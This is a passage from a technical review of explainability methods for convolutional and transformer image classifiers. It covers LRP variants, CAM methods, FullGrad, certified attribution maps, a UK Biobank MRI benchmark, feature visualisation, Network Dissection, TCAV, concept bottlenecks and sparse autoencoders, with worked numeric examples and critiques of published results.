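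The positive rule can make this worse with every layer. Suppose two units in each layer pass back 60% of their relevance to the unit directly before them and 40% to its neighbour. If class A starts with all its relevance on the first unit and class B with all of it on the second, the shares develop as follows:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 60%, 40% | 40%, 60% |
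| 2 | 52%, 48% | 48%, 52% |
| 3 | 50.4%, 49.6% | 49.6%, 50.4% |

After three layers, the two classes have nearly the same map. Negative shares could keep the maps different, but the positive rule has none. Real networks have many more units and uneven shares, so the maps need not become similar this quickly.

Two variants subtract the relevance of the other classes. Contrastive LRP starts with the target's score and divides the negative of that score equally among the other classes. With three classes and a target score of 6, the starting values are 6, −3 and −3. The version by Iwana and colleagues uses the gradient of the target's probability p_t. The target starts with p_t(1 − p_t), and every other class n starts with −p_t p_n. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the starting values are 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07, so the more probable of the other two classes gets the larger negative value.

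For a photograph labelled "spider web", their method removed the spider almost completely from the map. They report that it did better than the other LRP versions in tests on 50,000 ImageNet images. It did poorly when the object filled the whole picture or was only a minor part of it, as in a picture labelled "chocolate sauce". Both variants start from values that add up to zero, so conservation makes the whole map add up to zero too, before the methods discard negative pixels. Like Finer-CAM, these variants explain why one class scored higher than the others, but they no longer show how large its score was.

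### Relevance-CAM

Relevance-CAM, a method from 2021 that Eshghi and colleagues list among the gradient- and relevance-based CAMs, uses LRP to make maps at intermediate layers. It has three steps:

1. Pass relevance back from the output to the chosen layer, starting with a contrastive version of LRP.
2. Add up the relevance of each feature map over all positions, to get its channel weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add up the results.

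The method aims to avoid the noisy gradients of early layers, but its second step again gives each feature map a single weight. In the earlier example, an edge detector has an activation of 2 at a cat's whisker and at each of three fence posts. With the zero rule, and ignoring the contrastive start, the relevance is 10 at the whisker and −2 at each post. These values distinguish the whisker from the fence, but the method sums them into one weight of 4, so the map is 4 × 2 = 8 at all four positions.

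Relevance-CAM also counts the size of an activation twice, because relevance already includes it. Doubling all the activations of a feature map and halving the weights that lead out of it doesn't change the network's output. The relevance stays the same too, but the feature map contributes twice as much to the Relevance-CAM map. Grad-CAM doesn't have this problem, since the gradients halve when the activations double.

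### FullGrad and the share of the biases

In the earlier example with the score max(0, A_1 + A_2 − 5), HiResCAM's values add up to 8 rather than the score of 3, because they don't include the bias of −5.

FullGrad, which Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret published in 2019, gives every bias its own share. For a ReLU network with inputs x_i and biases b_m, the output is exactly

f(x) = Σ_i x_i ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_m b_m ∂f/∂b_m

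To see why, multiply the inputs and all the biases by a positive number t and leave the weights alone. Every sum in the first layer grows by the factor t, ReLU keeps that factor, and the same happens in the next layer, so the output also grows by t. Differentiating with respect to t at t = 1 gives the formula. (It holds wherever the gradients exist, and max pooling doesn't disturb it.)

For f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) at x = 2, the output is 3. The gradient with respect to the input is 2, so the input's share is 2 × 2 = 4. The gradient with respect to the bias is 1, so the bias's share is −1 × 1 = −1.

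FullGrad gives the weight no share of its own, because the weight affects the result only by multiplying the input. For both max(0, 2x − 1) at x = 2 and max(0, x − 1) at x = 4, the input's share is 4 and the bias's share is −1, although the weights differ. FullGrad therefore accounts for the whole output without showing how much of it depends on the values of the weights.

Complete attributions, which sum to the output, also don't solve the problem of saturation. For the saturated function from the previous section, f(a) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a) at a = 2, FullGrad assigns 0 to the feature and 1 to the bias outside the max. These values sum to the output of 1, but the feature again gets no credit, even though setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

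In a convolutional layer, a filter applies the same bias at every position, but the gradients differ between positions. The bias shares of each feature map therefore form a grid, and a deep network has thousands of these grids. To combine them into one picture, FullGrad takes the absolute values, rescales them, enlarges the grids to the size of the image and adds them up over feature maps and layers.

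This undoes much of the exactness. The absolute values of 4 and −1 add up to 5 instead of 3, and the picture no longer shows that the bias lowered the score. Rescaling can make a layer whose biases contribute almost nothing look as bright as one whose biases contribute a lot. Biases in fully connected layers have no position, so the picture can't show their shares. As with the fused maps in the previous section, a reader can't tell from the sum which layer made a pixel bright.

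### How much of CAM's advantage comes from the layer

Methods that go back to the pixels often produce speckled maps that seem much worse than Grad-CAM's. But they also explain more of the network. Rao and colleagues first made this argument in an earlier paper, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). They split a network into two parts:

f_full(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x))

An attribution method then treats f_pre as preprocessing and explains only f_explain. For Grad-CAM in its usual form, f_pre contains all the convolutional layers, while for a method that goes back to the pixels it is empty. Any method can use any split, so each was tested at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer of VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

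Their images were two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs, and the network had classified each photograph on its own with a confidence of at least 0.99. A map's score was the share of its positive values that fell on the photograph of the right class, so a uniform map scores 0.25. They made 2,000 maps per method in each of three settings, which differed in how much the other photographs could affect the class score.

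Some of the differences between methods vanished at equal depth. For a pooled network such as ResNet-18, this follows from algebra at the last layer. The gradient times the activation, summed over feature maps, is the Grad-CAM map before clipping, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and LRP's zero rule give the same map. So if Grad-CAM at the last layer outperforms one of these methods applied at the pixels, the whole difference comes from the choice of layer and the clipping.

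The last layer also suits the test. Its activations respond to whole objects and their parts, which Rao and colleagues expect to make localisation easier. The map only has to fall in the right quarter of the image, which requires much less precision than finding the right pixels.

Part of the remaining gap comes from speckle, or isolated high values in the maps. When Rao and colleagues smoothed the finished maps of some methods, localisation improved considerably, especially for integrated gradients, though the gain depended on the network's design. Smoothing spreads the isolated values over the regions where they are most frequent, but it uses no new information about the network, so it can't make a map fundamentally more faithful.

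They also warn against judging methods by a few pictures. They sorted the maps by localisation score and averaged them in groups, from the best 2% to the worst 2%. Most methods behaved consistently across the middle groups but very differently at the extremes, so an author who picks examples from the best maps can make almost any method look good.

### Maps that survive small changes to the image

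Attribution maps can also change a great deal after a change to the image that nobody can see, even if the network's prediction stays the same. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a way to guarantee that individual pixels of a map are stable:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, and compute a map for each noisy copy.
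2. In each map, label the highest K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Certify a pixel if it gets the same label with a probability above a threshold τ, and otherwise give no verdict.

For the certified pixels, the majority label is guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the image smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the summed squared differences over all pixel values. Because the method samples a limited number of noisy copies, the guarantee itself holds with a chosen level of confidence.

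For example, R is 0.17 when σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading a change of this size evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image alters each by about 0.0004, or a ninth of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A larger σ gives a stronger guarantee, but the network must then process noisier images.

Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-152 and a vision transformer. They measured the share of certified pixels, how many certified pixels were on the right photograph in a grid, and how far the network's confidence dropped when they removed the pixels certified as important. LRP and the masking method RISE offered the best balance across these measures. Neither is a CAM-style method, which counts against the idea that explaining the whole network must produce unusable maps.

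Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that drew the same circle on every photograph would have every pixel certified. Map resolution also affects the certified share. Grad-CAM's enlarged map has only a few dozen to a few hundred independent values, so neighbouring pixels tend to keep their labels together, while a pixel-level map can change one pixel at a time. Comparing their certified shares would again confuse the effect of the method with that of the layer. The faithfulness measure also depends on what replaces the removed pixels, as in ordinary deletion tests.

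### A test on 45,000 brain scans

Siegel and colleagues tested attribution methods on unaltered MRI scans in which they knew where the relevant information was. The scans came from 45,760 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. In surveys of earlier work on brain images, they found that Grad-CAM and its relatives were the most common explanation methods, followed by LRP.

They began by comparing maps from a network that had learned to estimate people's age from brain scans, using 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy people. The ventricles (fluid-filled spaces inside the brain) mattered more in the patients according to LRP and Grad-CAM, but less according to SmoothGrad and the gradient times the input.

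SmoothGrad is a simple method that adds random noise ε_m to the image n times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) Σ_m ∂y/∂x (at x + ε_m)

Siegel and colleagues averaged the gradients from 20 noisy copies of the image. The average is less speckled than a single gradient, but it measures how sensitive the output is to small changes and doesn't divide the output among the pixels.

Their conclusion that the two accounts of the ventricles can't both be true is too strong for SmoothGrad and LRP, which measure different things. When an output is saturated, for example, a region can contribute a lot to it even though changing the region slightly would hardly affect it. But the disagreement proves that a doctor couldn't read the network's reasoning from any one of these maps without knowing what the method measures.

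#### Targets with a known source

To get a known answer, the researchers changed the network's prediction target and left the images unchanged. They chose ten measurements of single brain regions, such as the volume of the caudate or the thickness of a fold in the cortex. Such measurements correlate with the size and age of the whole brain, so a network could estimate the size of the hippocampus from the ventricles. The researchers therefore computed the principal components of many other brain measurements (the main patterns of variation they share), used linear regression to predict each target from these components, and kept only the part that the regression couldn't explain.

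They then trained networks on scans with the target region blacked out. The share of variance the network could predict (R²) fell from 0.74 to 0.00 for the pallidum, and to between 0.00 and 0.04 for most of the other targets. The exception was the brain stem, where it fell only from 0.77 to 0.31. The paper gives the blacked-out margin around each region as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another, and the wider margin would locate the information less precisely.

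On the full scans, they trained a 3D ResNet-50, a version of ResNet whose filters slide through a volume. They used three metrics:

- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total absolute value that lies inside the target region.
- The true positive rate is the share of cases in which the target region is among the three most highlighted regions.
- The false positive rate measures how often a map has high values more than 2 cm away from the target region. "High" means above the 99th percentile of the values within that distance.

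#### Grad-CAM at four depths

The table gives the true positive rates for eight targets. The networks have four groups of layers, and the researchers computed Grad-CAM at the end of each.

| Target | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (last layer) | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Putamen, intensity | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
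| Caudate, volume | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.99 |

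A random ranking of the 101 regions would put the target in the top three about 3% of the time, so Grad-CAM at the first group is no better than chance. It improves with depth, but at the last layer it finds the right region in only 38% of cases on average.

Averaging gradients can't explain the failure at the last layer. Siegel and colleagues took their architecture from *Can Spatiotemporal 3D CNNs Retrace the History of 2D CNNs and ImageNet?* (Hara, Kataoka and Satoh, 2017), where every 3D ResNet ends in global average pooling and one fully connected layer. With this ending, Grad-CAM equals CAM, and HiResCAM would have given the same map. At the three earlier depths, where gradients can differ between positions, averaging may well have contributed. The study didn't include LayerCAM, which uses a separate gradient at each position and would have been a useful comparison at those depths.

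Siegel and colleagues blame a mismatch between Grad-CAM and brain scans. Grad-CAM relies on late layers that combine edges and shapes into objects, while a brain measurement may depend on something as simple as the brightness of a small area. They also point to Grad-CAM's coarse grid. If the networks kept the step sizes that Hara and colleagues give, neighbouring positions in the last layer are 32 mm apart in two directions and 16 mm in the third.

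The coarse grid could explain the pattern in the table, even though smaller regions did not do worse. Grad-CAM found the right pallidum in 71% of cases but never found the left putamen, although the putamen is larger. Because the researchers had aligned all the scans to a common template, each grid position covers nearly the same part of every brain. Grad-CAM can therefore succeed in most scans if the brightest grid position for a target is centred on the target region, and fail in nearly all of them if it is centred on a neighbouring region. Shifting the scans by half a grid step would test this explanation, because it should change which regions Grad-CAM finds.

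Clipping may also have made the maps less accurate. The networks predicted measurements scaled to an average of zero, so roughly half of the true values were negative. In a person with an unusually small caudate, the evidence from the caudate should lower the prediction, and standard Grad-CAM sets such evidence to zero. The researchers took absolute values before scoring the maps, but this would not have recovered evidence that had already been set to zero. Clipping alone doesn't explain a rate of 0.00, though, because some maps for people with above-average values should still have been correct.

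Large receptive fields are a third possible cause. The network can gather information about the putamen at one position and store it at a different position in a feature map, and a map of the last layer shows only where the information ended up.

#### LRP's false positives

LRP had the opposite problem, with high values far from the target. The table gives the false positive rates averaged over the same eight targets. In the final layer, all four LRP versions used the zero rule with a small stabilising constant. The flat rule divides relevance equally among a filter's inputs, whatever their values or weights.

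| Method | First layer | Middle layers | Average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | α2β1 rule | α2β1 rule | 0.54 | 0.22 to 0.98 |
| LRP | Flat rule | α2β1 rule | 0.36 | 0.08 to 0.86 |
| LRP | Positive rule | Positive rule | 0.56 | 0.15 to 0.99 |
| LRP | Flat rule | Positive rule | 0.42 | 0.09 to 0.94 |
| SmoothGrad | – | – | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.22 |

Changing the rule in the first layer alone lowered the average rate by a quarter to a third. The network and its predictions were the same, so these differences come entirely from the method. They may also point to the cause, because Siegel and colleagues suspect that extreme brightness values in the scan inflate the relevance, and the flat rule is the one that ignores brightness. They also suspect rules that favour high-contrast edges, such as the border of the ventricles, and rules that discard or reduce negative effects. The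 gradient times the input, which amounts to the zero rule in every layer, did well in their tests, so they attribute the problem to rules tuned to photographs rather than to LRP itself.

Some of these highlights may not be false. Suppose hippocampal volume is g + l, where g reflects the size of the whole brain and l, the corrected target, is a local deviation unrelated to g. A network given the whole scan can measure g + l at the hippocampus, measure g elsewhere, and subtract. With the hippocampus blacked out, it can measure only g, which doesn't help to predict l, so R² falls to zero. The blackout test would therefore give the same result even if the network used other regions.

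Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that in medicine, a map should still prioritise the region directly related to the target. That is reasonable for a medical tool, but it is a different standard from faithfulness. The difference also affects how to interpret SmoothGrad's low rate. If a network estimates g from the whole brain, each point outside the target has only a tiny gradient, and SmoothGrad leaves those points dark even though they matter together.

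This doesn't excuse Grad-CAM's low true positive rate. The network can't predict the target without the region, so a map that leaves the region out of its top three has missed something essential.

#### SmoothGrad and the reversed ranking

SmoothGrad found the target region in at least 99% of cases for all eight targets. It also did well on harder tasks. In one, the researchers created two "artificial diseases" by labelling people as patients if one regional measurement was high and another was low, so a good map had to mark both regions. In another, networks predicted the total volume of white matter lesions, which lie in different places in each person, and SmoothGrad located the lesions better than the other methods. Its maps needed smoothing and a threshold that kept only the highest 1% of values. The researchers chose that threshold because it scored well, but they applied it to every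 method, and the methods ranked the same when each used its own best threshold.

They repeated the main analysis with a 3D DenseNet-121 and again found that SmoothGrad did well and that LRP and Grad-CAM did poorly, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one architecture. But DenseNet, as Hara and colleagues use it, also ends in global average pooling, so the replication doesn't show whether the result holds for networks with other endings.

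Siegel and colleagues found the reverse order on photographs. Using a standard ResNet-50 and 7,769 outlines of objects in ImageNet images, they found that Grad-CAM and LRP had high relevance mass accuracy, while SmoothGrad did worse. They take this as evidence that Grad-CAM and LRP suit photographs but fail on brain scans because the two kinds of image are so different.

The two tests differed in more than their images, though. In the brain scans, the target region is where the network must get its information. In the photographs, the outline shows only where the object is, and the network may use the object's surroundings or just one part of it. The brain-scan test therefore comes much closer to measuring faithfulness, while the photograph test measures localisation. The brain networks also mostly predicted a number, while the photo network predicted a class. The researchers discarded negative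 values for photographs but kept their magnitude for brain scans. Objects in photographs are also large compared with a step in the last layer's grid, which favours Grad-CAM. A fairer comparison would need photographs in which the location of the usable information is known, or brain targets as large as the objects.

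## Methods that show what intermediate units respond to

A heatmap can mark a bird's head without showing whether the network used its colour, shape or texture. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The heatmap was brightest on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe, and would look the same whether the network had relied on the stripe's colour, its shape or both. The maps for other birds also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body.

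Finding out which property the network detected requires looking at its units. A unit here is either one filter together with the feature map it produces, or a single activation in a fully connected layer.

### Images that activate a unit

Feature visualisation uses only the trained network to create an image that makes a chosen unit respond strongly. *A review of visualisation-as-explanation techniques for convolutional neural networks and their evaluation* (Mohamed, Sirlantzis and Howells, 2022) describes the procedure. The procedure starts from an arbitrary image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel, and changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats the last two steps until the activation stops rising, while the network's parameters stay fixed.

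If a unit computes max(0, 2x_1 − x_2) from two pixels with values between 0 and 1, its gradient at (0.5, 0.5) is (2, −1). Gradient ascent from that point brightens the first pixel and darkens the second until the image is (1, 0), which shows that the unit responds to a bright pixel next to a dark one.

In a real network, this procedure tends to produce extreme pixel values and fine, unnatural patterns. Researchers therefore penalise large values, blur the image between steps, or restrict the search to pictures from an image generator. The resulting images are easier to interpret, but these constraints may produce some of what they show.

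Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) applied the method to GoogLeNet and found that successive layers respond to edges, textures, patterns and finally parts of objects. A simpler alternative is to pick the photographs in a dataset that activate a unit most. These look natural, but if all of them show dogs on grass, we can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the dogs or the grass.

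Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the synthetic image feature visualisation produces for a unit can be unrelated to how that unit responds to photographs. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) that could tell photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy. On photographs, the manipulated unit responded to feathers. During feature visualisation, it copied a unit that responds to donuts, so the resulting image showed a donut. Manipulating the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they used a different method to make all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same image, without any loss of accuracy.

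Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They made synthetic images for the class units in the last layer and compared the activations these images produced in every layer with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers.

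This is good evidence against using synthetic images to explain how the network reaches a class score. It is weaker evidence against visualisations of early units, because the test covered only images made for the last layer.

Geirhos and colleagues also note that the highest and lowest points of a function reveal little about the rest of it. Between x = 0 and x = 1, both x^10 and x^(1/10) rise from a minimum of 0 to a maximum of 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is 0.001 and the second is 0.93. They prove that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee a better prediction of the other values than always guessing the midpoint. This worst-case result doesn't show that the images usually mislead. They advise using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real photographs as well.

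### Matching units to labelled concepts

Network Dissection labels units by measurement instead of by eye. It needs a trained network, a set of photographs, and the location of each concept in each photograph. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a separate segmentation network to mark 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The procedure has three steps:

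1. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all photographs.
2. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU) between the area where the unit exceeds its threshold and the area that shows the concept.
3. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU.

The output is a label and a score for each unit. Bau and colleagues left out matches below 4%.

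They applied the method to a VGG-16 that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer kinds of object (28) but more parts (25). Unit 150 in the last layer matched airplanes with an IoU of 9%, although the network was trained only on scene labels such as "runway" and "hangar". A simple threshold on this unit's output distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

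The method limits how high an IoU can be, so 4% or 9% is not necessarily a poor score. If sky covers 20% of all positions, even a perfect sky detector has an IoU of at most 1/20, or 5%, because it exceeds its threshold at only 1% of positions. Scores for large and small concepts are therefore hard to compare.

A low IoU can also mean that the unit responds to other things. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A unit that responds to both airplanes and bridges gets only the label with the larger overlap. If that label is "airplane", a reader would misinterpret the unit's response to a bridge. The method also can't find a concept that is missing from the list. Its labels inherit the errors of the segmentation network, which had a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects.

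### Removing units to see whether they matter

A label shows that a unit's activations coincide with a concept, but not that later layers use those activations. If a unit detected airplanes perfectly but all its outgoing weights were zero, Network Dissection would still label it "airplane", even though the unit would have no effect on any class score.

Bau and colleagues tested for such an effect by setting units in the last convolutional layer of the scene classifier to zero, without retraining. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images, then tested groups of units on other photographs. The four most important units for "ski resort" had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

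| Units left in the layer | "Ski resort" against all other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average across all 365 classes. Removing the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

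This is strong evidence that the network relies on a few units for each class. It supports the units' labels less directly, because setting a unit to zero removes everything it responds to. If the "snow" unit also responds to white walls, the experiment can't show whether the snow or the walls mattered. One could check whether removing the unit affects only photographs that contain snow.

The table also helps clarify an older dispute. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues concluded from ablation experiments that units responding to a single class may even harm a network's performance, and that studying them could mislead. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that a unit's selectivity predicts fairly well how important it is for accuracy on specific classes. A unit's effect on one class can differ greatly from its effect on overall accuracy. Removing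 the 20 units that are decisive for ski resorts changes the accuracy over all classes by less than one percentage point.

### Directions for concepts

A network may represent a concept by a combination of many units. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced, looks for such a combination. It treats the activations of a layer as a point in a space with one dimension per activation, and a concept as a direction in that space. The user defines the concept after training, by supplying example images. The steps are these:

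1. Run the network on images that show the concept and on images that don't, and record the activations of one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept vector v.
3. For each image of the class under study, multiply the gradient of the class score by v, entry by entry, and add up the products: S = Σ_i v_i ∂y^c/∂a_i. This is how fast the score rises when the activations move in the direction of the concept.
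4. Summarise S over all the images of the class.
5. Compare the result with that for random images.

The original method reports the share of images for which S is positive. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that instead averages S and uses a t-test for the comparison with random images. The two measures can disagree. If S is 0.1 for three images and −5 for a fourth, the share is 75%, which suggests that the concept supports the class, but the average is about −1.2.

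The output is a single number for one concept, one layer and one class. It has no location, but it can be used to answer a question that a heatmap leaves open. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of whether the concept "woman" matters to a network's score for "doctor". The heatmaps that Selvaraju and colleagues made for their classifier of doctors and nurses gave only indirect evidence of this, by highlighting faces and hair.

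The result depends on the examples. If all the images of stripes show zebras on grassland, the direction may represent zebras or grass as much as stripes. A successful classifier in step 2 proves only that the layer contains information about the concept. Step 3 connects this information to the class score, but if the score is saturated, the gradient can miss a concept that matters.

### Concept labels that don't match what the network uses

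Post-hoc concept bottleneck models are meant to explain a network's predictions entirely in terms of named concepts. They keep the trained layers, compute a score for each concept from the activations, and train a new classifier on these scores alone. A user can then see that an image was assigned to a class because it scored high on "striped" and "red".

The new classifier can be accurate even if these names are wrong. Suppose the original class score is 3a_1 − a_2, and the new classifier computes "striped" as a_1 + a_2 and "red" as a_1 − a_2. Then "striped" plus twice "red" equals the original score, whatever a_1 and a_2 respond to.

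Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. If the activations vary in only m dimensions and the original classifier is linear, a classifier can recover the original predictions from m random directions. This is consistent with their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where models with named concepts were about as accurate as models with the same number of random directions.

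To check the concepts themselves, they used artificial images of objects with known shape, colour and texture, in 36 classes. In the table, "trained classifier" is the usual new classifier, and "correct rule" is a fixed rule that would always find the right class if the concept scores were right.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
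|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

In the last three rows, another pretrained network supplied the labels. The trained classifier is nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy provides no evidence that the concepts are right. With the correct rule, accuracy falls to 4% in the worst case, barely above the 3% expected from guessing.

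Random errors in the labels did little damage because, unlike systematic errors, they average out during training. For example, if a labelling network marks "boat" wherever there is water, the concept score for "boat" will come to represent water.

Grounding DINO had a concept accuracy of 85% but a class accuracy of only 4%. Its concept accuracy is probably high because each image shows only a few of the concepts, so a model can be right most of the time by marking concepts as absent. Schmalwasser and colleagues did find that Grounding DINO struggled to detect the concepts in these simple drawings.

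They propose measuring how strongly the label errors correlate with the network's activations, and they prefer Grounding DINO because its average correlation is the lowest, at 0.142 compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But Grounding DINO did by far the worst with the correct rule, so the correlation alone is a poor guide to choosing a labelling network.

A concept bottleneck replaces the original classifier with a new one, so even correct concepts explain only the new model's decisions. The original network may have used other information from the same layer.

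### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from the activations, without labels. It is based on the idea of superposition, which *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction instead of its own unit. A unit then takes part in several features, which would explain why some units respond to unrelated things.

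The input is a large collection of activation vectors from one layer, often one vector per image patch. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the equations. For an activation vector e, the encoder computes the feature values z, and the decoder uses them to rebuild e:

z = ReLU(W(e − b) + b′)

ê = b + Σ_k z_k d_k

Here W, b and b′ are learned parameters. Each d_k is a learned direction of length 1, and together these directions form the dictionary. It usually has more directions than e has entries. In the basic version, training minimises the following quantity, averaged over all the activation vectors:

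‖e − ê‖² + λ Σ_k z_k

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes most feature values to zero. Other versions fix the number of active features instead. The output is the dictionary and, for each patch, a list of active features. People usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

Suppose a layer has two units, one for "red" and one for "square", and a red square gives e = (3, 4). The dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. There are two exact ways to rebuild e:

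- 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with feature values that add up to 7.
- 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a single feature value of 5.

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so the penalty favours the single feature, "red square". This description is accurate and sparse, but it merges two properties that the network represents separately. If the class weights for the two units are 2 and −1, the colour contributes 6 to the class score and the shape contributes −4. The combined feature contributes 5 × (2 × 0.6 − 0.8) = 2, which is the correct total but does not show that the colour raised the score and the shape lowered it.

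#### How interpretable the features are

Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 sparse autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three vision transformers and three image collections. Their two main measures of interpretability were a description score and a monosemanticity score. For the description score, a captioning model describes each cell of a 4 by 4 grid over an image. A language model reads the captions and feature values for five images that strongly activate a feature, and describes the feature. It then uses this description to predict the feature's values in ten other images, five that strongly activate it and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The monosemanticity score is higher if the images that activate a feature resemble each other.

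The table gives the ranges of the share of variance reconstructed (R²) and the average scores over the nine autoencoders of each design.

| Design | Share of features active | R² | Description score | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with a penalty | 50% | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK, keeps the largest values | 20% | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit, adds features one by one | 0.8% | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

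All the autoencoders reconstruct the activations well, but their interpretability scores are low. The matching pursuit design has the highest description score but the lowest monosemanticity score. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough.

The basic design is a poor test of the general idea, because an autoencoder with half of its features active is hardly sparse. The description score can also be low because the captions are vague, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. The score does measure something real, since shuffling the captions lowered it from 0.35 to about zero in one test. In a survey of 16 participants, the language model's scores also agreed moderately with theirs, with a correlation of 0.62 across 14 images. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, and the survey covered only two features, "branches" and "water".

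Retraining the autoencoder can also change the dictionary, because training starts from random parameters and several dictionaries may fit the same activations about equally well. One run might learn "red" and "square", while another learns "red square" and "blue square". Chiaburu and colleagues cite several recent studies that found the learned features fragile or unstable. Training several autoencoders and comparing them is worthwhile, since a feature that appears in only one of several runs may reflect the autoencoder more than the network.

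#### Whether the network uses the features

Even a feature with a clear meaning may have no effect on the output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* warns that consistent top images don't establish such an effect and calls for controlled interventions. The usual intervention subtracts z_k d_k from the activations and runs the rest of the network on the result. If the class score changes, the network was using something in that direction.

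*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains autoencoders on patch activations from an intermediate layer of a vision transformer and aims to test each feature by changing it. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that changing features reliably steered the images a diffusion model generates. This is causal evidence that those features affect that model's images, but it doesn't show which features an image classifier uses.

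### One heatmap for each unit

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues developed, shows both where the evidence was and which unit detected it. It runs layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) from the class score back to a chosen layer. There it keeps the relevance of one unit, sets that of all the others to zero, and continues to the pixels:

R_i = Σ_j s_ij δ_j R_j

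The shares s_ij are the same as in ordinary LRP, and δ_j is 1 for the activations of the chosen unit and 0 for all others. The heatmaps of all the units in a layer therefore add up to the ordinary LRP map. In the earlier example, an edge supports "cat" through a whisker unit and counts against it through a wire unit. CRP shows these two contributions, 10 and −4, in separate maps instead of showing their sum, 6.

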